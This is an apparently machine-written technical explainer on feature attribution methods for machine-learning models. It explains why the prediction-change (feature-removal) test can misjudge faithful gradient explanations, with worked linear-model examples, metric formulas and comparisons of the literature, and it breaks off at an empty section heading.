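# Prediction change as a test of feature attributions, and why it can misjudge faithful local explanations

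## What does a feature attribution claim about a model?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a credit record) a number meant to show how that feature bears on the prediction. Developers use these numbers to debug models, and a doctor may see them as a coloured map over a scan. Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers therefore need ways to test attributions. One test, prediction change, removes features in the order the attribution gives and tracks the model's output. Whether this test is fair depends on which of two things the numbers mean.

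The model takes an input x with d features, x₁ to x_d, and returns a score s(x), the number to be explained. A classifier has one score per class, and an explanation concerns one class at a time. The score may be the predicted probability or the logit, which is the raw output before the model turns it into a probability. The attribution is a list of d numbers, a₁ to a_d, one for each feature. By convention, a positive number means the feature supports the score, a negative number means it counts against the score, and the size gives the strength. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate this with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

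But "supports" can mean either that slightly increasing the feature would raise the score, or that the score is higher than it would be if the feature had a neutral value.

### Slopes and shares

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two meanings with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

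C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂

Suppose the investor wants to know where to put the next dollar. The slopes are enough to decide this, regardless of how much the investor already holds, because a dollar in x₁ returns 1.05 and a dollar in x₂ returns 10. Now suppose that x₁ is 100,000 dollars and x₂ is 1,000, so that C is 115,000, and the investor asks where that capital came from. The answer is 105,000 from x₁ and 10,000 from x₂. (The paper prints the contribution of x₂ as 1,000, which is a mistake, since the contributions must add up to 115,000.) So x₂ ranks first by slope and x₁ ranks first by contribution, and both rankings are correct.

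Slopes and contributions also have different units, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*. A slope is measured in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in units of output. In a model that predicts rainfall from temperature, the slope would be in millimetres per degree and the contribution in millimetres.

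Contributions, unlike slopes, must be measured against a reference input, called the baseline. In the example, the baseline is an investor who put in nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defend the use of a baseline by analogy with blame, since blaming an event on a cause means comparing it with what would have happened without the cause. For image models they suggest a black image. Other common choices are the average of the data, a sample from the training set or a blurred copy of the input.

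The choice of baseline can change which feature contributes most. If the baseline is an investor who puts 95,000 dollars in x₁ and nothing in x₂, the difference to explain is 15,250 dollars, of which x₁ accounts for 5,250 and x₂ for 10,000. The ranking by contribution has reversed, although the slopes are still 1.05 and 10.

### The methods and their formulas

*The Directed Prediction Change* (Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2025) calls slope methods "local" and contribution methods "baseline-oriented". Below, b is the baseline and aᵢ is the attribution of feature i.

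| Method | Family | Formula for aᵢ | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | local | ∂s(x)/∂xᵢ | How fast the score rises as feature i rises, starting from x |
| SmoothGrad | local | average of ∂s(x + e)/∂xᵢ over random noise e | The same slope, averaged over noisy copies of the input |
| LIME | local in intent | wᵢ, where w minimises Σ π(z)·(s(z) − w·z′)² + Ω(w) | The weight of feature i in a simple linear model that imitates the score near x |
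| Gradient times input | baseline-oriented, b = 0 | xᵢ · ∂s(x)/∂xᵢ | The slope at the input times the feature's distance from zero |
| Integrated Gradients | baseline-oriented | (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂s(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα | The average slope on the straight line from baseline to input, times the distance feature i travels |
| Shapley values | baseline-oriented | Σ k!(d − k − 1)!/d! · [s(S and i) − s(S)] | The score change when feature i switches from baseline to actual value, averaged over all orders of switching |
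| Occlusion | baseline-oriented | s(x) − s(x with xᵢ = bᵢ) | The score lost when feature i alone goes back to its baseline value |

In the LIME row, z runs over altered copies of the input, z′ records which features are switched on in each copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to x, and Ω penalises complicated explanations. In the Shapley row, S runs over all sets of the other features, k is the size of S, and s(S) is the score with the features in S at their actual values and the rest at baseline.

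The gradient can be used to predict the effect of small changes to the input. If the input changes by a small amount e, the score changes by roughly the sum of each feature's slope times its change. For a linear model this holds exactly and at any distance, so the gradient fully describes how the model responds. For a curved function it may hold only very near the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. Integrated Gradients returns 1, because the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline and 0 for the second, which gives an average slope of 0.5 over a distance of 2.

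Sundararajan and colleagues treat the zero as a defect because one of their axioms requires a non-zero attribution whenever the input and baseline differ in a single feature and have different predictions. That axiom is about the change from a baseline, but zero correctly describes what happens when x moves slightly away from 2.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is harder to classify. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted its explanations to match the model's behaviour near the input, which is the aim of a local method, but the meaning of the fitted weights depends on how the software alters copies of the input. For tabular data, Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) that the default version, applied to a linear function, returns numbers proportional to the function's coefficients, which are its slopes. They also warned in *Explaining the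 Explainer* (2020) that poor parameter choices can make LIME miss important features.

For images, LIME switches off whole patches of pixels and fills them with a replacement colour, which serves as a baseline. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, showed that for a linear model, the number LIME gives a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of weight times the difference between pixel and replacement, which makes it a share of a score difference. They also compared LIME's top five patches with the top five from Integrated Gradients summed over the same patches, measuring overlap as the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer but 0.35 for InceptionV3, a deep image classifier, where a random choice would give about 0.05. Iselborn and colleagues still list LIME as local.

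The baseline-oriented methods can also give different attributions for the same input. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to s(x) − s(b), but this doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. Take the score min(x₁, x₂), a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole difference of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that it is "somewhat subjective" which to prefer. Occlusion gives each feature 1, since setting either one to zero reduces the score to 0, so the attributions add up to twice the difference they should explain. On a linear model with weights wᵢ and a zero baseline, every baseline-oriented method in the table returns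 wᵢxᵢ.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. Shapley values, for example, depend on what "without the feature" means. An analyst can replace the missing features with reference values, or average the model's score over the values those features tend to take given the ones that are present. The two approaches agree in general only if the features are statistically independent.

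### When the signs disagree

Slopes and shares can also have opposite signs. Hui, Abbot and Webber (2026), in *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product*, use the model x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the score is 2. The gradient is (1, −1), and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 1), so the two methods give x₂ opposite signs. Both are correct, because raising x₂ would lower the score, and having x₂ at −1 rather than 0 adds 1 to it. At least in a linear model, a share has the same sign as the slope when the feature is above its baseline and the opposite sign when it is below.

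Reading a share as a slope would be a mistake here, because moving the input in the direction (1, 1) doesn't change the score. Hui and colleagues argue that this makes Integrated Gradients a poor guide for scientists who want to influence the outcome. Ancona and colleagues hold instead that people usually want an explanation to give the effect of a feature's presence. Mamalakis and colleagues consider the two equally valuable. The disagreement seems to be about uses, since finding the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision requires slopes, while auditing why a loan applicant scored below the average applicant requires shares.

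It is easy to overlook the baseline in such comparisons. Mamalakis and colleagues take the function sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at (0, 0), where the slopes are 1 and 0. They attribute the whole output of 1 to x₂, because sin 0 is 0 and cos 0 is 1. This is correct if the baseline is a point where both terms are zero, such as (0, π/2). If the baseline is (0, 0), it is the same as the input, so both features get an attribution of zero.

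### Two meanings of "local"

"Local" also has a second meaning in the literature. A local explanation explains one prediction, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs. In that sense, every method in the table gives local explanations, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. But Ancona and colleagues call the baseline-oriented methods "global", and Iselborn and colleagues dropped the term because it can cause this confusion. Geoscientists use a third pair of names.

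| Source | Slope at the input | Share of a score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | local | global |
| Mamalakis and colleagues | sensitivity | attribution |
| Iselborn and colleagues | local | baseline-oriented |
| Hui and colleagues | sensitivity | attribution |

### Faithful or merely plausible

An attribution can be right or wrong about the model, whichever kind of number the method returns. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons the model did not use.

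An explanation can look absurd and still be faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which all the wolves stood in snow and none of the huskies did. On new pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. When it misclassified a husky as a wolf, LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Snow is a poor cue for recognising wolves, but the classifier did rely on it. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

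The reverse case is more worrying, and testing an explanation on its users may not expose it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when it is wrong and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would misrepresent how the model works. Ancona and colleagues similarly object that people who judge maps by eye favour those that match their expectations over others that may be closer to what the network does.

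Faithfulness is hard to check directly because nobody can supply correct explanations to use as labels. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that people would not need an explanation if they already knew how the model reached its prediction. An odd-looking map might come from a faulty method, a faulty model or side effects of altering the data, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could tell these apart. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that a method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same after someone randomises the model's weights. Passing that check is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method can react to the weights and still misreport them.

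Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by building cases where they know the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues used decision trees and logistic regressions that use at most ten features per prediction, and LIME recovered over 90 percent of those features on average. This shows that LIME can find the right features in simple models, but it doesn't test whether the numbers it assigns them are right. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network on 450,000 synthetic images to judge whether circular or square frames cover more area. The network was right on more than 99 percent of new images, so they could treat circle pixels as evidence for "circles" and square pixels as evidence against. They add that this answer key is valid when the baseline is a blank image. The key therefore applies to shares, and a gradient that scored badly against it might still describe the slopes perfectly.

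"Accurately reflects the model" therefore doesn't specify which fact about the model the explanation should reflect. Linear models are unusual in that the correct answers are fully known for both slopes and shares: the slopes are the weights wᵢ, and the shares are wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). Anyone who proposes a test for attributions can try it on linear models first.

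## How is prediction change computed?

Computing prediction change doesn't require a list of correct attributions. If an attribution correctly identifies the features that raise a model's score, removing those features should lower the score, and anyone who can run the model can check whether it does. Removing a feature usually means replacing its value with a baseline value, since most models can't process an input with a missing value.

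The evaluator takes one input x and then:

1. computes the attribution, a₁ to a_d;
2. sorts the features from the highest attribution to the lowest;
3. replaces the first feature on the list with its baseline value, runs the model on the altered input and records the score;
4. leaves that feature at its baseline, replaces the next one and records the score again, continuing until every feature is at its baseline or a fixed number of steps is over.

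Write x⁽ᵗ⁾ for the input after t steps, so that x⁽⁰⁾ is the original input. Iselborn and colleagues define the prediction change at step t as the score after the step minus the score before it:

PCₜ = s(x⁽ᵗ⁾) − s(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾)

They call this quantity a "drop", but the formula gives a negative value when the prediction falls. This report uses the formula's sign convention.

Features can be removed in most-relevant-first order, starting from the top of the list, or in least-relevant-first order, starting from the bottom. A perturbation curve plots the score against the number of features removed. If the attribution ranks the features correctly, the most-relevant-first curve should fall early and the least-relevant-first curve should fall late.

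The name "least relevant" can mislead, because when attributions have signs, the bottom of the list holds the features that count most strongly against the score, and removing them should raise it. The bottom holds unimportant features only if the method gives no negative values. One such method is the version of the gradient that Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used for images in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It combines the slopes of a pixel's three colour channels into a single magnitude, which discards their signs.

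A step can remove more than one feature. Iselborn and colleagues always take 20 steps. Their credit data has 20 features, so each step removes one. Their skin images have 224 × 224 pixels, so 20 equal steps would remove about 2,500 pixels each. Running both orders takes 40 model evaluations per explanation.

### Which score to track

The evaluator has to keep the class fixed throughout. If the model first predicts "malignant" and its prediction changes partway through, the curve still follows the score for "malignant". The choice between logit and probability also affects the size of the steps in the curve. Iselborn and colleagues compute attributions from the logit but track the probability, which they describe as common practice. In a two-class model like theirs, the logit and probability always move in the same direction, but a given change in the logit moves the probability much less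 when the probability is already close to 0 or 1. The step sizes therefore depend partly on the model's initial confidence.

Some two-class models return a single number that is positive for one class and negative for the other. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) uses such a model to classify recordings of brain activity. If the output is −2, removing the evidence behind the decision should raise it towards 0, so a procedure that counts only falls would penalise a good attribution. Its evaluation therefore removes the channels with the most positive attributions first when the output is positive, and those with the most negative first when it is negative. Flipping the sign of both the output and the attributions when the output is negative would have the same effect.

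### A worked example

Suppose a model gives the probability that a bank approves a loan, based on the applicant's income (x₁), length of credit history (x₂) and existing debt (x₃). Each feature is scaled so that 0 is the average applicant:

s(x) = 0.1 + 0.5 x₁ + 0.3 x₂ − 0.1 x₃

The applicant is at (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is the average applicant, (0, 0, 0). The score is 0.8 at the input and 0.1 at the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives (0.5, 0.3, −0.1), which adds up to the difference of 0.7. (The gradient happens to give the same three numbers, because each feature is exactly 1 above its baseline.)

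| Step | Most relevant first: removed | Score | PCₜ | Least relevant first: removed | Score | PCₜ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.8 | | nothing | 0.8 | |
| 1 | income | 0.3 | −0.5 | debt | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | credit history | 0.0 | −0.3 | credit history | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| 3 | debt | 0.1 | +0.1 | income | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The steps add up to −0.7 in both orders. This is true of any model and any order, as writing out the sum shows:

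PC₁ + PC₂ + … + PC_d = [s(x⁽¹⁾) − s(x)] + [s(x⁽²⁾) − s(x⁽¹⁾)] + … + [s(b) − s(x⁽ᵈ⁻¹⁾)] = s(b) − s(x)

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the first and last scores. An attribution made of random numbers would give the same total of −0.7. A good attribution can differ from a bad one only in how early the score falls.

This holds only if the evaluator removes all three features. An evaluator who stops after two gets −0.8 in most-relevant-first order and −0.2 in least-relevant-first order, because the two runs have removed different pairs of features.

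The procedure also uses only the order of the attributions, not their sizes. An attribution of (90, 2, 1) would produce exactly the same curves as (0.5, 0.3, −0.1), even though it wrongly gives debt a positive number. An attribution can therefore pass the test with numbers that are badly wrong.

The loan model adds its features up, so each feature has the same effect wherever it comes in the order, but most models aren't additive. One example is the score min(x₁, x₂) from the previous section, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Replacing either feature with its baseline value lowers the score from 1 to 0, and replacing the other then changes nothing. The steps are −1 and 0 in either order, so every possible attribution gives the same curve. Prediction change therefore can't help us choose between the different attributions that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give here.

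### From a curve to a single number

To compare methods over many inputs, researchers need to reduce each curve to one number. Samek and colleagues use the area over the perturbation curve, which is the average fall below the original score in most-relevant-first order. For L steps it is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

The subtraction is in the opposite order from PCₜ, so a fall in the prediction counts as positive and a higher area is better. In the loan example, the area is (0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7)/4 = 0.5. Some papers instead report the area under the curve, where lower is better.

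The same formula in terms of the steps makes the role of the order plain:

AOPC = −1/(L + 1) · Σₜ (L + 1 − t) · PCₜ, with t running from 1 to L

A fall at step 1 lowers every later point on the curve, so it counts L times, while a fall at the last step counts once. For the loan, the weights are 3, 2 and 1, so the result is again (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1)/4 = 0.5. When a model adds up its features, as the loan model does, the area is largest if the biggest falls come first.

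An area over the curve is hard to interpret alone. The average over all six possible orders of the three loan features is 0.35, so 0.35 is the score to expect from guessing. Even the reverse of the right order, with debt first and income last, scores 0.2. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, object to the most-relevant-first curve partly because it needs a random ordering for comparison and can't show that a method has put the features in reverse.

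The area between the perturbation curves solves both problems by using the two orders together:

ABPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [s(x⁽ᵏ⁾ least relevant first) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾ most relevant first)]

In the example, the gaps between the curves are 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0, so the area is 0.3. Reversing the attribution swaps the curves, so the area becomes −0.3. Random orders give an average area of 0. The table compares the right order with two wrong ones.

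| Order, most relevant first | Sum of steps | Area over the curve | Area between the curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, credit history, debt | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| credit history, income, debt | −0.7 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| debt, credit history, income | −0.7 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

Samek and colleagues first proposed the area between the curves in an appendix, mainly to choose a way of removing image regions. They noted that this area reflects the quality of the attribution, the scoring function and the removal method. A low value could therefore come from any of the three.

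The measure has other names, and its formula varies slightly between papers. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) calls it the degradation score and credits it to Schulz and colleagues. *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) leaves out the starting point and divides by the number of steps, which would change the 0.3 in the example to 0.4. Values from different papers are comparable only if the formulas match.

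### Giving early steps more weight

A gap between the curves after the first removal depends only on the features at the very top and bottom of the ranking, while a gap near the end depends on almost all of them. Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), in *Perturbation Effect*, therefore introduced a version that weights early gaps more heavily. With n points on each curve, and Lᵢ and Mᵢ for the heights of the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first curves at point i, it is

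Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

Point 1 is the intact input, where the gap is always 0. In a run of 20 removals, the gap has a weight of 0.86 after the first removal, 0.14 after the tenth and 0.0001 after the last. In their 2025 paper, Šimić and colleagues also divide the sum by its largest possible value, so the result lies between −1 and 1 for probabilities. The loan example has four points with weights of 1, 27/64, 8/64 and 1/64. The weighted sum is 0.33 and its largest possible value is 36/64, so the result is 0.58.

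Every prediction-change score that Iselborn and colleagues report for a method is a weighted area of this kind. A higher score is therefore better, even though the value at each early step in most-relevant-first order should be as low as possible.

An average over many inputs can hide the fact that a method works very well on some and fails on the rest. Šimić and colleagues therefore also report a consistency score, which is the share of inputs with a positive weighted area minus the share with a negative one. If the area is positive for 80 of 100 inputs and negative for 20, the score is 0.6. They then combine this score and the weighted area into an index. The index is the harmonic mean of their absolute values, or 0 if their signs conflict. Because the index drops the signs when they agree, a method that reverses every ranking gets the same value as one that gets every ranking right. They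 accept this because a user could flip such a method's output, but the index can mislead anyone who doesn't also check the signs.

### From flipped pixels to image regions

The test began with black-and-white images of handwritten digits. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced an attribution method that passes the score backwards through the network's layers until each pixel has a share of it. To test the method, they flipped pixels between black and white in order of their shares and tracked how the prediction changed.

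Flipping a pixel differs from replacing it with a baseline. Bach and colleagues point out that the evidence for a "1" includes the absence of a horizontal bar at the top, since a bar there would make it a "7". Flipping a blank pixel there adds ink, which tests whether the absence matters, while replacing it with a blank baseline changes nothing.

A colour pixel has no opposite state, so Samek and colleagues generalised the method to other kinds of replacement. They also replaced regions instead of single pixels, and called the new method region perturbation. They divided each image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their attribution, and filled them one by one with random colours, starting with the most relevant. They reasoned that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They also tried average colours, random colours that follow the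 statistics of real images, and a blurred copy of the original, and the choice affected the curves considerably.

Each square covered 0.157 percent of the image, and Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 percent, because they cared only about the order of the most relevant regions. Computing time may have been another reason, since they repeated each run ten times to even out the random colours and averaged over 5,040 images per dataset. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a workstation with 20 processor cores. Because they stopped early, the steps in this experiment do not add up to a fixed total, so the areas depend on which squares the attribution selected as well as on their order. They used the procedure to compare three ways of producing heatmaps, with a random order as the reference.

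### Related removal tests

Many researchers have since proposed variants. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identifies 362 papers that introduce or modify a metric for explanations, and sorts the metrics into 41 groups. The group of metrics that remove features in the order of an attribution has 75 papers, about one in five. Only evaluation on datasets with known answers has more, with 119, and the median group has 5. These counts reflect how much effort has gone into designing the tests, not how often people run them.

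DFKI, the German research centre behind the review, publishes an accompanying online catalogue that covers a wide range of variants. Some remove a fixed number of features at once instead of one after another. Some track accuracy or a statistical distance between predictions instead of the score. Others count how many features must be removed before the predicted class changes.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines several of these metrics in one notation. The table below adapts its definitions and applies them to the loan example. "Top k" means the k features with the highest attributions. The last three rows use k = 1, so the only top feature is income. The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of 0.1.

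| Metric | Procedure | Quantity | Better if | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion curve | remove features, highest attribution first | area under the score curve | lower | 0.25 |
| Insertion curve | start from the baseline and restore features, highest attribution first | area under the score curve | higher | 0.65 |
| Comprehensiveness | remove the top k at once | s(x) − s(x without the top k) | higher | 0.5 |
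| Sufficiency | keep only the top k | s(x) − s(top k alone) | lower | 0.2 |
| Prediction gap on important features | add random noise to the top k | average size of the score change | higher | 0.04 |

"Deletion curve" is another name for the most-relevant-first perturbation curve. The insertion curve is the least-relevant-first curve read from right to left, as the DFKI catalogue notes, because restoring the top k features to a baseline input gives the same input as removing all the others. In the loan example, the insertion curve's values are 0.1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. The match is exact only if both tests use the same baseline. In the original versions for images, deletion sets pixels to zero, while insertion starts from a blurred copy of the image.

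Comprehensiveness and sufficiency each correspond to one point on these curves. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score after the top k features are removed, so its average over all values of k, including zero, is the area over the perturbation curve. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both come from work on text, where the evaluator can delete words instead of replacing them with a baseline value, though the model then receives a shorter and perhaps ungrammatical sentence.

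Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Suppose a model's score is the larger of two feature values, both features are 1, and removing a feature sets it to a baseline of 0. Removing either feature leaves the score at 1, so the top-ranked feature has a comprehensiveness of 0, the same as a feature that doesn't matter. Keeping only that feature also leaves the score at 1, so its sufficiency is 0, which means that it is enough to produce the whole prediction. Shanklin and colleagues use a four-feature model to prove that the two metrics can also rank the same pair of attributions in opposite orders.

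The prediction gap differs from the other measures in the table because the noise moves a feature around its actual value rather than towards a baseline. Suppose the loan applicant's income were only 0.2 above average instead of 1. Removing income would then lower the score by 0.1 instead of 0.5, so its comprehensiveness would be a fifth as large. The prediction gap would stay at 0.04, because in a linear model it depends only on the slope and the size of the noise.

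## Why can an exactly correct gradient score no better than a random order?

The gradient of a linear model describes exactly how the output responds to changes in the input. It can still score no higher than random numbers on the prediction change test, because the test moves each feature all the way to its baseline value instead of changing it slightly. The effect of that move depends on the feature's starting value.

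### Slope times displacement

Take the linear model s(x) = c + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. The gradient gives feature i the number wᵢ. Replacing the feature with its baseline value bᵢ lowers the score by

wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

which is the feature's contribution. Write uᵢ for the displacement xᵢ − bᵢ. The gradient ranks features by wᵢ, but the order that makes the score fall fastest is the order of wᵢuᵢ, and the gradient of a linear model contains no information about uᵢ.

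A displacement can upset the ranking through its size. A feature with a slope of 10 that sits 0.01 above its baseline contributes 0.1, while a feature with a slope of 1 that sits 2 above contributes 2. It can also upset the ranking through its sign:

| Slope | Feature's position | Effect of removal | Effect that would suit its place in the gradient's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | above baseline | score falls | fall |
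| positive | below baseline | score rises | fall |
| negative | above baseline | score rises | rise |
| negative | below baseline | score falls | rise |

In the second and fourth rows the slope is correct and the test counts it as an error. Iselborn and colleagues also sort the possibilities into four cases and find that prediction change misjudges two of them. (Their text has the score rising when a feature with a positive slope decreases. This is a slip, and it changes which cases fail.)

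The gradient's order also depends on the units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its slope by 1,000 and may move it to the top of the list, even though the predictions and contributions stay the same. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, divided each input by its standard deviation, but they note that neither this nor scaling to the range 0 to 1 accounts for the particular input and baseline being compared. In most of their tests, the gradient scored close to or below a random order. They find it unsurprising that methods that use the baseline do better, because the baseline also defines the criterion.

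How badly should the gradient do on average? Let (t) stand for the feature removed at step t. The mean drop over all d steps is

D = 1/d · Σₜ (d + 1 − t) · w₍ₜ₎u₍ₜ₎

This is the area over the perturbation curve without the starting point, where the drop is always 0. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so ranking features by gradient gives the same removal order every time. Averaging D over many inputs therefore replaces each u₍ₜ₎ with the corresponding feature's mean displacement. If the displacements are symmetric about zero and independent of the weights, these means are all zero, and so is the average of D.

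In a random order, each feature is equally likely to go at any step, so its average weight in the sum is (d + 1)/2. The expected mean drop at one input is

(d + 1)/(2d) · Σᵢ wᵢuᵢ = (d + 1)/(2d) · [s(x) − s(b)]

Its average over the inputs is zero as well, by the same assumption. The gradient and the random order have the same expected score.

The argument requires only that each feature's displacement average zero, not that it be symmetric. Using the mean of the data as the baseline guarantees this zero average. Every fixed order then averages zero, even if the features are strongly correlated. Iselborn and colleagues used a mean baseline, and their gradients of linear models scored only marginally better than random attributions. The cancellation is approximate in their case because they tracked the probability, which isn't linear in the features.

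### A worked example

Let the model be

s(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

with a baseline of 0 for every feature. Input A is (−1, 1, −1, 1), with a score of −2, and input B is (1, −1, 1, −1), with a score of 2. The gradient is (4, 3, 2, 1) at both. The contributions are (−4, 3, −2, 1) at A and (4, −3, 2, −1) at B.

At A, the gradient's order removes x₁ first. This moves x₁ from −1 to 0 and raises the score from −2 to 2, a drop of −4. Removing x₂ then lowers the score by 3, to −1, so the total drop from the start is −1. The table shows each order through to the end.

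| Input | Order | Features removed, first to last | Drop after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | contributions | x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁ | 3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1.75 |
| A | gradient | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | −4 | −1 | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |
| A | random (expected) | any | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −2 | −1.25 |
| B | contributions | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4.25 |
| B | gradient | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
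| B | random (expected) | any | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Averaged over A and B, the order of contributions scores 3, the gradient's order scores 0 and a random order scores 0.

A and B are not unusual among the 16 inputs in which every feature is either 1 or −1. The averages over all 16 are 2.5, 0 and 0. The gradient scores above the random expectation at the eight inputs where x₁ is 1 and below it at the other eight. It explains the model equally correctly at (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1), but it scores 7.5 at the first, the highest value any order can reach there, and −7.5 at the second, the lowest.

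The area between the curves has the same problem. The gradient gets −2 at A and 2 at B, while the contributions get 4.8 at both. Random orders average 0, which Hama and colleagues proved for any model, including those whose features interact. Explaining the opposite class leaves the area unchanged, because changing the sign of a linear score reverses both the gradient's order and the sign of every contribution, and the two reversals cancel.

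### Why contributions do best

The property behind the contributions' success is Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced. An attribution satisfies it, for a given number n, if the attributions of any n features add up to the fall in the score when those n features go to the baseline together:

Σ aᵢ over i in S = s(x) − s(x with the features in S at baseline), for every set S of n features

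When n is the total number of features, this is completeness. When n is 1, it requires each attribution to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, which is how occlusion is defined. In the example, the contributions of x₁ and x₂ at A add up to −1, which equals the fall in the score when both features are removed (from −2 to −1). The gradient fails even at n = 1, because it is 4 for x₁, while removing x₁ gives a fall of −4.

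Iselborn and colleagues use the property in their Theorem 1, which gives two conditions that together guarantee a method is optimal under prediction change. The first is that the method satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n from 1 to d, both at the input and at every partly removed version of it on the way to the baseline. The second is that the method has "consistent rankings", meaning that it puts the remaining features in the same order at each of these points.

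The proof uses a telescoping sum. Let S be the features removed in the first k steps. Then

Σ aᵢ over i in S = s(x) − s(x⁽ᵏ⁾) = Σₜ [s(x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) − s(x⁽ᵗ⁾)] = −Σₜ PCₜ, with t running from 1 to k

With k = 1, the attribution of the first feature removed equals the fall it causes, so starting with the highest attribution gives the largest possible first fall. The same argument applied to the altered input x⁽¹⁾ shows that the feature with the highest attribution there causes the largest fall at step 2. The evaluator doesn't recompute the attributions at x⁽¹⁾ but continues down the original list, which still gives the right feature under the premise of consistent rankings.

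The other premises already imply this one. Sensitivity-n applies both to a set S and to S with one more feature i, and subtracting the first equation from the second shows that removing i after S lowers the score by exactly aᵢ, whatever S contains. So the attributions of the remaining features can't change as features are removed, and neither can their order.

Each removal subtracts the feature's attribution from the prediction, so the total fall after k steps is the sum of k attributions. No set of k features has a larger sum than the k with the highest attributions. The most-relevant-first curve is therefore never above the curve for any other order. This is a stronger result than each removal being the best next step, and it means the order stays optimal however heavily the evaluator weights the early steps. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*,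 describe the same structure in terms of sets: when the features' effects are additive, the best set of n features is contained in the best set of n + 1, so one ranking gives the best set of every size.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that pixel flipping is faithful when the model is linear, provided the evaluator tracks the score and not the accuracy. Removing the pixel that contributes most to one class may leave the accuracy unchanged if that pixel contributes just as much to a rival class. By Theorem 1, the conclusion is right for contributions, but pixel flipping can fail for gradients, and this failure is easiest to prove in a linear model.

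### How far the theorem reaches

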